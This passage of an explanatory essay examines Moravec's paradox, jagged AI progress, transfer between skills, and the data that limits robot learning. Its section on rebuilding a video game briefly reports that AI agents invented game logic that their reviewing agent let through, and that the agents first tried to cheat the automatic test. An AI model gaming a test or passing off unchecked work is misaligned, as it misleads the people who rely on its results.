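Erdil thinks a skill's age only partly explains how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill will be hard to automate if it is old and being better at it greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because communicating well is of little use when nobody else can, and general reasoning is too new to meet the first.

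Evolution can't have encoded these skills directly in our genes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. So evolution must have worked mainly on the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person then learns the skills. For old, valuable skills, the brain's learning methods are probably much better than AI's, so AI needs more data and computing power to match them.

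This also suggests why people misjudge difficulty. They tend to judge a task by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Walking seems easy because nearly everyone does it well, while mathematics seems hard because a top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one. Erdil's forecasting rule is that AI should first automate the tasks with the largest gap between the best and the average performer among people with the same amount of training.

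In December 2024, he expected AI to make early progress in mathematical and scientific reasoning, software engineering, writing, music, digital art and parts of senior management. He expected AI to take longer to do the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He thought it would do the work of teachers and pharmacists sooner than those jobs because, although they work in person, they don't need unusual dexterity.

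The gap between the best and the average person is hard to compare across tasks. A reader of Erdil's essay objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far better than ordinary people. Another replied that an ordinary adult could walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the winner's time, but wouldn't beat a chess champion even with 4.5 times as long to think. This reply compares a ratio of times with the chance of winning a game, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

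AI has progressed in mathematics and software as Erdil forecast, though theories based on data or feedback would have predicted the same. The evidence for his forecast about management is weaker, since AI managers struggled in simulated projects. Driving is evidence against his forecast, because it depends heavily on perception and AI already drives better than the average driver in several cities.

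Moravec's simpler version has a different problem. If older abilities were harder to automate, running should be harder than handling objects, because animals moved around long before any of them had hands. Yet robots can now outrun the fastest sprinters but can't reliably fold clothes. In 1998, Moravec listed locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the last abilities that computers would match. AI is now far ahead in running and short written conversations, but far behind in handling objects. Erdil could reply that evolution improved our hands unusually fast, but without a separate measure of that, the theory could explain almost any order after the fact.

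*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 tasks in US jobs. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. But Schaal had AI models score the tasks on factors taken from the theory, such as how much human performance varies, so the results show what the theory implies for jobs but they don't test whether it is right.

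### Narayanan's critique

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers care about tasks that people find easy and AI can't yet do, such as playing soccer, because people have shown that these tasks are possible. They also care about tasks that computers do far better than people, such as searching the web, because those are useful. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs or deciphering lost scripts.

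Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec planned tasks like stacking blocks in a small world with fixed rules, and such programs broke down on real problems. Reasoning about law or medicine takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. So there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine can learn without the older skills underneath it. He thinks it matters more whether a domain is closed, with complete rules as in chess, or open. In an open domain like law, an AI can't write millions of arguments and quickly learn which ones are good.

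Narayanan's main example of a failed prediction is computer vision. People used to cite it as proof of the paradox, but object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. The main ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s. Anyone relying on the paradox would not have predicted this improvement, and Narayanan warns that robotics could surprise people in the same way. He thinks the paradox makes people needlessly alarmed about superhuman reasoning and too complacent about robots.

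There is already some evidence that Moravec's paradox gives false comfort about how slowly robots will improve. Benjie Holson, who proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of everyday tasks such as frying an egg, told Scientific American that robots had done almost all of them within three months. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. However, doing a task once is still much easier than doing it every day in an unfamiliar kitchen.

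The vision example weakens the popular rule more than it weakens Moravec's own argument. He thought machines lacked the computing power to see well, and their vision did improve once that power became cheap. But he misjudged which method would work, and in 1991 he listed neural networks among the decade's overhyped fads.

### How selection can create a paradox

A simple example shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Let a be the number of tasks that are easy for both people and AI, and d the number that are hard for both. Let b be the number that are easy only for people, and c the number that are easy only for AI. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is:

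r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A correlation of 0 means that a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI, and −1 means that the order of difficulty is exactly reversed. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, and researchers give less and less attention to those that are easy for both people and AI or hard for both.

| Tasks noticed | Easy for both | Hard for both | Easy only for people | Easy only for AI | Correlation |
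|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | −0.67 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | −1 |

Selective attention to certain tasks can even make a positive correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look negative. Suppose 40 tasks are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for AI. The true correlation is +0.6. If researchers notice every task on which people and AI differ but only a tenth of those on which they agree, they will measure −0.43.

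This shows only that neglect could have created the paradox. It also doesn't refute Moravec's original claim, because he compared two groups of skills and didn't claim that difficulty is reversed across all tasks. It is also unclear how to count "all tasks". Adding single digits could count as one task or as a hundred, and that choice would change the correlation.

An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, also attributes the paradox to selective attention and concludes that how hard a task is for people is mostly unrelated to how hard it is for AI. One commenter questions whether difficulty has a single scale. Counting objects and multiplying numbers may each have their own scale, with human ability covering only a narrow band of it. Within each kind of task, problems that are harder for people could then also be harder for AI, even if AI were far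 better than people at one kind and far worse at the other.

### Tests on sets of tasks

The few tests available fit that picture fairly well. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three AI models on five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Within each kind, puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for AI, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The correlations between the models themselves were about as high, at 0.60 to 0.72.

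*CogToM* (2026) found something similar for questions about what other people think, know or perceive. On most types of question, models did better where human experts agreed more. The exceptions were questions on which the experts almost always agreed but the models averaged only 30% to 80%. The models did worst on questions about what someone can perceive.

Comparisons between different kinds of task are more consistent with the paradox. Google's test of easy questions, for example, found a correlation of −0.64. But the researchers chose those questions through the kind of selection Narayanan describes. With only 19 categories, the confidence interval is also wide, from roughly −0.25 to −0.85.

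*Artificial Effort* (2026) makes a fairer comparison in one respect, because it used tasks that economists had designed to make people work during experiments. Models scored 100% on addition, which economists consider demanding, but did poorly at counting zeros, which they consider easier. This fits Moravec's paradox, but the models also struggled with Sudoku, which is hard for people too. A handful of tasks is too few to show whether the paradox holds in general.

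### Where the two accounts disagree

AI proofs of famous theorems fit both accounts. Moravec would expect AI to do well here because the proofs require abstract reasoning, and they also belong to a closed domain in which a computer can check every step. Robots' failures at housework fit both too, because housework is physical and homes are unpredictable. Physical tasks in closed settings and abstract tasks in open ones better distinguish the two accounts.

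Many of these cases support Narayanan's view. Robots do well at fixed factory tasks and on an empty running track, but much worse when there are obstacles. METR requested AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, although designing evaluations is abstract work that requires no movement.

Results on simple visual puzzles support Moravec's paradox. Counting the loops in a picture has one right answer, and a developer could generate millions of practice pictures with answers. Yet in July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported that the best of six leading models answered 10.6% of such questions correctly, while three people averaged 96.1%. On 11 of the 17 kinds of question, the best model answered no questions correctly. Newer models may do far better, since GPT-6.2 Astra did well on the pictures in Google's test. Still, the 2012 breakthrough didn't solve all of vision.

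Narayanan's account also doesn't fully fit AI progress in 2026. In January, he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved." Mathematics has fixed rules, but the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far more open-ended than a narrow game. Forecasting world events is even more open-ended, and the best AI systems now roughly match professionals at it. Whether a domain is closed or open seems to predict AI's progress better than whether a task is abstract or physical, but it doesn't explain all of that progress.

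The forum post listed geopolitical forecasting as hard for both people and computers. As AI improves, some tasks that were hard for it become easy, so any correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI describes only the time when it was measured.

### A study that could settle the matter

A convincing study would need a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which Schaal used, would cover paid work, and time-use diaries could add unpaid activities such as cooking and child care. The list would still leave out tasks that nobody can do or would bother to record, so the answer would apply only to ordinary human activity.

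Researchers would then draw about 200 tasks at random, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.2. For each task, they would measure people's error rates, the training people need, and the gap between average and top performers. Training would have to include practice in early childhood, since adults forget how long they took to learn to walk. Other raters would judge how open each task is and how quickly its results can be checked, without knowing how well AI does at it.

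Researchers would also need to follow the tasks for years and record when AI reached a fixed standard of cost and reliability. If Erdil is right, AI should reach that standard late on tasks where people's performance varies little, even when feedback is plentiful. If Narayanan is right, the amount of variation should do little to predict when AI reaches the standard, once researchers control for how open a task is.

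Nobody appears to have done this. The closest attempt is *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which tested AI agents on 108 computer tasks such as filing an expense claim. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour, which is the opposite of the popular paradox. But only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for the agents, which had trouble with things people barely notice, such as closing a pop-up window that moves.

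The designers chose tasks that would challenge AI, so they probably left out many that are easy for both humans and AI. They also measured difficulty by how long a task takes, though longer tasks aren't always harder. Every task took place on a computer, so the results can't test Moravec's claims about moving through the physical world.

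## Why does AI master some tasks before others?

AI tends to master a task early when people have left many records of doing it, a computer can check the results, feedback comes quickly, failures do little harm, and developers have worked hard on it. Software development has all five advantages, so we can't tell from its rapid progress which matters most.

### Records and automatic checks

Pretraining depends on recorded human work. Programmers have left an enormous amount of it as text, but experimental scientists have left much less. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes her husband, a chemist who builds parts for his own experiments, works out why they don't quite fit the purpose, and builds new ones. An experienced colleague could advise him over the phone, so in principle an AI could too. But the colleague's advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of tinkering, which hardly anyone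 writes down.

Automatic checks let a model improve beyond human examples because they supply the scores for reinforcement learning. For a math problem, a program can compare the final answer with the right one. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run millions of them. This method works much less well for planning a child's summer, where a parent has to consider camps of different lengths, their reviews and where the child's friends are going. Toner points out that this isn't very demanding intellectually, but it is hard to write a program to distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one.

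### Delay, cost and developers' choices

The tests for a small program might finish in ten seconds, so one computer could run them more than three million times in a year. A business strategy might take three years to succeed or fail, and more computers won't shorten that wait. Developers can sometimes avoid it by training AI on past cases whose outcomes are already known, which may partly explain why AI has done well at forecasting.

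In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how much such delays matter. Narayanan argues that AI agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, and that this limits how fast AI can progress. He also thinks the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between agents that work well and agents that don't. A user can ignore a bad research report, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake may already have spent the money.

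Toner describes an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its employees. Claude sold metal objects at a loss and showed little interest when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15. Anthropic could afford such mistakes in a shop the size of a fridge, but no company would let a model learn to run a supermarket chain this way. Errors are also more likely when an agent deals with the public, because some people will try to trick it, whereas nobody tries to trick a scientist's research assistant.

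Developers also choose what to train for. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a set of 1,700 expert-built training tasks, with hidden tests to grade each attempt. A developer could pay experts to build a similar set for managing university grants, but it would have less reason to. Customers everywhere want help with coding, while Toner expects that a model trained to master Georgetown's system would have to start again elsewhere.

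### Rebuilding video games

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games have shown how much an automatic check can help. A game's developers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine instructions sold to customers. Decompilation works backward from those instructions to source code. In its strictest form, matching decompilation, the new source code must compile into exactly the same bytes as the original game.

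Decompiling even a moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. In October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that it broke the community, according to Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that agents can compare their code with the original for hours without a person grading it. It also credits better tools and the volunteers, who had already spent five or six years on many of the games that AI finished.

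*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project without such a check, which used AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game, and their version started, displayed its menu and loaded maps.

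The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. In one case, they replaced a simple memory lookup with a method orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent missed many of these problems because it accepted the other agents' written explanations instead of comparing their code with the original.

Heumann then added an automatic test that passed or failed each function (a small unit of code). Tom's Hardware reports that the agents first tried to cheat the test. By October, after three months in total, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would cost about €1,200 through subscriptions and at least $200,000 without them.

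This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the agents also had two more months to work. The test guided existing models and didn't train new ones, though a developer could also use it as a training reward. A perfect score wouldn't guarantee good code. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis wants the result to look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written. Code can match every byte by exploiting a quirk of the compiler and still be hard to understand, so meeting that standard needs human judgment.

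### Two mathematical models

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tries to explain why an AI can do one task well and fail at a very similar one. He places tasks along a line and assumes that the AI knows the correct answers at scattered points. Between two known points it has to estimate, and the correct answers vary randomly enough to make long gaps risky. If a gap has length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is:

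σ² = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. If the known points fall at random with an average density of λ, the average gap is 1/λ. But the gap around a task averages 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the span they are on averages 6.8 meters over the crossing.

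The expected squared error over all tasks is 1/(3λ), where λ is the density of known points, so doubling the density halves the error. However, the standard deviation of the gaps between known points always equals the average gap length. So more training makes the AI better overall, but its weak spots remain just as bad relative to its average.

Even if the relative unevenness doesn't change, most of the weak spots that cause serious failures could disappear for someone who needs a fixed level of accuracy. In Gans's model, the share of tasks in gaps longer than g is (1 + λg)e^(−λg). If the average gap starts at 1, about 20% of tasks lie in gaps longer than 3. Doubling the density λ cuts this to 1.7%, and doubling it again leaves less than 0.01%.

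Gans's basic model also assumes that knowledge is equally dense everywhere on average, so it can't explain why AI mastered math before event planning. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step improves some skills more than others. Shu and Wei treat the total size of these steps as a fixed budget and measure the share that goes toward each skill. A skill that barely affects the training score receives little of the budget, however useful it might be later.

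Their main theorem states that if the budget stays concentrated on a few skills, the gains will be uneven:

variance of gains ≥ α² × variance of training effort − a small error

Here α is the smallest improvement that a unit of effort can produce. The proof has a gap because its assumptions allow some skills to improve faster than others for the same effort. Suppose one skill gains two points per unit of effort and another gains one. If the first gets one unit and the second gets two, both gain two points despite the uneven effort. The theorem holds if all skills respond about equally to training, which is a much stronger assumption.

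A second theorem shows that when more of a fixed budget goes to one skill, the minimum gain the theory guarantees for the others falls, unless training that skill also improves them. Shu and Wei report no experiments. They suggest measuring how concentrated the effort is early in training and testing whether this predicts later unevenness better than the model's size does. The result may depend on how researchers divide ability into skills.

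### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI masters some abilities late because they leave few traces in its training data. The paper's main example is metacognition, which includes noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another. Someone writing a report may do this several times, but the finished report won't show it. The paper makes similar arguments about lifelong learning, emotional intelligence and coming up with new explanations for puzzling observations.

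Researchers asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practicing three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but often set up illegal positions, which the chess software already used in the app could have caught. In a separate session, the researchers told Anthropic's coding agent about its failures several times, but it kept using the same approach. The researchers accept that newer models may manage this task.

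Mineault and colleagues also looked for signs of weak metacognition in METR's time horizons. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Since GPT-4, the ratio has been about 0.2, so success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would under a constant risk. But the ratio has barely changed while the 50% horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They infer that models have come to make fewer errors without getting much better at recovering from them.

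They put the human ratio at 0.04 and suggest that people recover from errors much better. This comparison is doubtful. It uses a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes for METR's human testers, so a ratio of 0.04 implies that skilled professionals fail a fifth of four-minute tasks. Many of those failures probably had other causes, such as a tester giving up or lacking the right expertise.

The argument about tests has a different weakness. Mineault and colleagues sorted 37 benchmarks that AI companies had used to present three models, and found that very few measured abilities such as flexibility or social reasoning. However, they used an existing classification that had put these abilities in its third tier because AI researchers had rarely explored them. Companies' tests would therefore be expected to neglect them too, and the shortage of tests doesn't show that models lack these abilities.

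One proposal is to train AI on people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity as they work, starting with about 500 hours of recordings. This might help, but it may not always be necessary. AI's rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that ordinary AI research can provide at least some of the flexibility AI lacks.

### Does training on math improve other skills?

These obstacles would matter less if skills transferred well. Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether a model could train mostly on games, code and simulations, then pick up messy real-world tasks quickly. Narayanan agrees that transfer this strong would count against his speed limit.

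*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models and found that most of those that did well in math failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The team then trained copies of one model on the same math problems. Some copies imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, while another used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.

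| Training on math problems | Math | Other reasoning | Tests needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating detailed solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Imitation improved reasoning but badly damaged simpler skills, while reinforcement learning improved all three averages. So the training method matters as well as the subject. But more than half of the last column's gain from reinforcement learning came from one test of answering questions in a conversation, and the score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. These tests also have correct answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended work.

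Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended replies directly in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a small model on 5,000 math problems or 5,000 chat requests. For the chat requests, they scored replies with a reward model, a second AI that had learned from people's preferences. For the math problems, they tried both a reward model and an automatic check. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's replies to another model's.

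| Training | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on automatically checked math problems produced 45% of the gain from chat training on one chat test and 71% on the other. This transfer is substantial, though part of it may have occurred because the untrained model couldn't answer properly in a chat. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a wider range of subjects, still didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two tests.

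In the other direction, chat training improved math and code about as much as math training did. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always need a task with a checkable answer. A reward model can replace an automatic check when people can easily say which reply they prefer. This is much harder for a business strategy or a research plan, because people may prefer a plan that later fails.

Transfer between closely related tasks is easier to find. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that training a Chinese model on 1,700 expert-built tasks raised its scores on six outside coding benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. It also completed 5 of 20 projects that take several hours, up from 1. The model's working habits changed in ways the training tasks rewarded, so these results are only weak evidence that the gains would extend beyond coding.

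Transfer is harder to measure in the leading models. Cotra points out that testing for it requires knowing what a model trained on, which companies don't disclose. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AI's progress in forecasting, for example, came from training on math and code or from training on forecasting questions.

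## Is lack of data what holds robots back?

Lack of data is probably a large part of why robots struggle to handle objects, but more recordings alone may not be enough. People have written down much of what they know but have rarely recorded exactly how their hands move. Developers of robot foundation models, which learn many physical tasks before adapting to particular robots and jobs, therefore have to create most of their data.

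### What a robot training example contains

Any piece of text can serve as a training example for a language model. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that the robot equivalent is usually a recording of a task. For each moment, the recording contains camera images, the robot's state and the movement the robot made next. The model receives the images and the state and predicts the movement, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded movements. This method is called behavioral cloning, a form of imitation learning.

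Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent version from Physical Intelligence. Their model takes in up to four camera views, a few seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables." It predicts the next 50 movements, about one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer prediction. In simplified form, training makes this average as large as possible:

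average of log π(a | o, c)

Here a stands for the movements the robot made, o for what its cameras and joint sensors recorded, and c for the instruction. The model gave those movements probability π(a | o, c).

A model trained to copy recordings never learns what to do after dropping a sock if every recording shows the task going well. If some recordings show sloppy work, it copies that too. Ai and colleagues address this by labeling recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, then asking for top quality and no mistakes when the robot is working. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model without these labels worse, while a model with them kept improving.

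### Where the recordings come from

Teleoperation produces the data that most closely matches the job, because it comes from the robot that will do the job. But every hour of data takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem to be useful.

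The robots themselves have become much cheaper. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) describes assembling an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls for under €5,000, about a tenth of what his team's setup at OpenAI cost around 2020. But the lower price doesn't reduce the hours somebody has to spend operating the arm.

Operators also watch the scene with their own eyes, so they rarely need to move the robot's cameras. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that had to put a flower in a vase. The camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the vase's opening, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without demonstrations, moved the other arm until its camera could see the vase, then put the flower in. A model trained only to copy teleoperators would have had few examples of this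 to learn from.

People can record demonstrations without a robot by doing ordinary work with a pair of wearable or handheld grippers that track their movements. They can work at close to normal speed and with some sense of touch. The equipment is cheap and portable, but a person's arms can move in ways that a robot's can't, so the model still has to adapt to each robot.

Video of people may be enough to train robots for some tasks. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that a system called HumanEgo learned four tasks, each from 30 minutes of human demonstrations, and succeeded 92.5% of the time on average. Training on these demonstrations worked 41% better than training on teleoperation data that took equally long to collect. Four tasks are too few to show how widely this method works.

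There is far more video on the internet. YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, according to roboticist Ken Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). Many of these videos show people cooking or folding laundry. But software can't reliably recover precise 3D finger movements from flat video, and the video doesn't directly show how hard someone is squeezing.

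Simulation can produce almost unlimited data, including motor commands. It works well for walking because the simulator mainly has to model the contact between feet and ground and the robot's own body, which its designers know in detail. If the robot slightly misplaces a step, it usually has time to correct with the next one.

Handling objects depends on details that are much harder to simulate. Fingers and objects touch along edges that keep shifting, soft surfaces deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot can therefore learn a grasp that works in simulation but fails on a real glass, a loss of performance called the sim-to-real gap.

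Robots that already have jobs could record data at little extra cost, but most factory robots repeat the same few movements, and their owners save little of the data. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, does save its data. Over four years, its machines collected 22 years of robot data while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one package for every seven seconds of data. Although the packages vary a great deal, the robots do nearly the same task each time.

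### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimated in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. This is plausible, since reading 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, at 240 words per minute would take about 90,000 years without a break. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. He pointed out that at that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

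He wasn't predicting that it would take that long. He proposes combining learning with older engineering methods so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work sooner. For example, engineers already have equations for how an arm must bend to reach a given point, so robots don't need data to learn that. Working robots then record data that improves them and prepares them for related tasks, as when Ambi's machines went from sorting packages to stacking them. A million robots working nonstop would record 100,000 years of data in about five weeks, but someone would first have to build that many robots that are useful enough to employ.

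Less than three months later, the California startup Generalist announced a much larger dataset. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. By April 2026, the company had over 500,000 hours.

| Data | Hours | Years |
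|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | 876 million | 100,000 |
| All of YouTube (Goldberg) | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Ambi Robotics' working robots | 193,000 | 22 |
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's essay | about 9,000 | 1 |

The comparison flatters Generalist somewhat, because Goldberg was counting recordings of robots. Generalist trained its base models on recordings of people wearing its devices.

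At 10,000 hours a week, growing the dataset from 500,000 hours to 876 million would take about 1,700 years. If it doubled every six months instead, it would take just under 11 doublings, or five to six years. Generalist's growth so far is consistent with both rates. Its dataset went from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months, which is a little over 10,000 hours a week and also roughly a doubling every six months.

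Neither result is a forecast. Datasets for language models doubled about every six months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Potter cites, but their developers mostly gathered text that already existed. For robot data, somebody has to perform each new hour of movement. In the last six months of the doubling scenario, more than 400,000 people would have to record full time.

That would be expensive but possible. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $13 billion, not counting equipment, checking or unusable recordings. This is close to the amount reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*. So if investors were confident that this much data would produce a general-purpose robot, they could probably pay for it.

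Nobody knows whether it would, because an hour of text and an hour of movement aren't equivalent. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, which could be on any subject. An hour of robot data at 50 movements per second contains 180,000 movements, but each one is nearly the same as the one before, and the tenth shirt is folded much like the ninth. This suggests robots might need even more hours of data than language models. CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?* reports that researchers expect complex physical tasks to take much more data.

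On the other hand, robot models start with training on other kinds of data. π0.7, for example, is built on a Google model already trained on text and images, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a refrigerator is. The right target could be far below or far above 876 million hours.

### Does more data make robots better?

Generalist's main evidence is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data grows:

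L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the general training data. L is the model's error in predicting the next movement after further training on a particular set of tasks. D_c and α are constants that Generalist estimates for each set. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and increasing it from 500,000 to 876 million hours would cut the error by about half.

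A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a more successful robot. The robot could move differently from the person in the recording and still fold the shirt, or copy almost every movement and drop the glass at the end. Two people doing the same job will also often move differently, so some error will remain however much data is added, even though the formula implies that it would fall almost to zero.

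Generalist ran blind tests on real robots and found that adding general training data raised their success rates. But its smallest models, with one billion parameters, soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. The company also concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume.

In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1. The table compares it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that skipped the general training.

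| Task | GEN-0 without general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns give the clearest evidence that the recordings help, because the main difference between them is the general training. GEN-1 had about twice as much data as GEN-0, but it also had better training methods, including reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from the data. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task.

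These are company results on tasks the company chose, and Generalist says GEN-1 didn't reach 99% on everything it tried. Even 99% may not be enough. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at that rate a robot working continuously would spoil about three boxes an hour. Some jobs also take much more data to teach. An employee told The Robot Report that the tasks in another demonstration took 2 to about 80 hours of recording.

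*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August, reports that Generalist's next model could sometimes learn a task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any further training. The company tested it on ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or a jar, and it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%. For some tasks, a real robot could copy a demonstration recorded in simulation, though the model had never trained on simulated data.

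Physical Intelligence's results also suggest that the variety of the data matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on unfamiliar short tasks than when they removed a random 20%. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data, it is hard to be sure a task is really new.

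In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that had never been used to collect laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. This is impressive, but the operators were working through an awkward machine and could presumably have folded the shirts far more reliably by hand.

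### An independent test

Results were much worse when outsiders chose the tasks. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Local evaluators made up tasks with whatever objects they had, then watched two systems attempt each one without knowing which was which. Across 5,699 comparisons in September and October, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. Success averaged 31% on the tasks evaluators considered easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

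The test included π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, but not π0.7 or any of Generalist's models. It therefore doesn't refute the companies' results, but nobody has independently confirmed them on such varied tasks either.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave five specialized robot models 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. They recorded the demonstrations with the robots and in the places used for the tests, which made the tasks much easier than working in an unfamiliar home. The table shows average success over five tasks on each of two robot arms.

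| Model | Low-cost arm | Research arm |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% |
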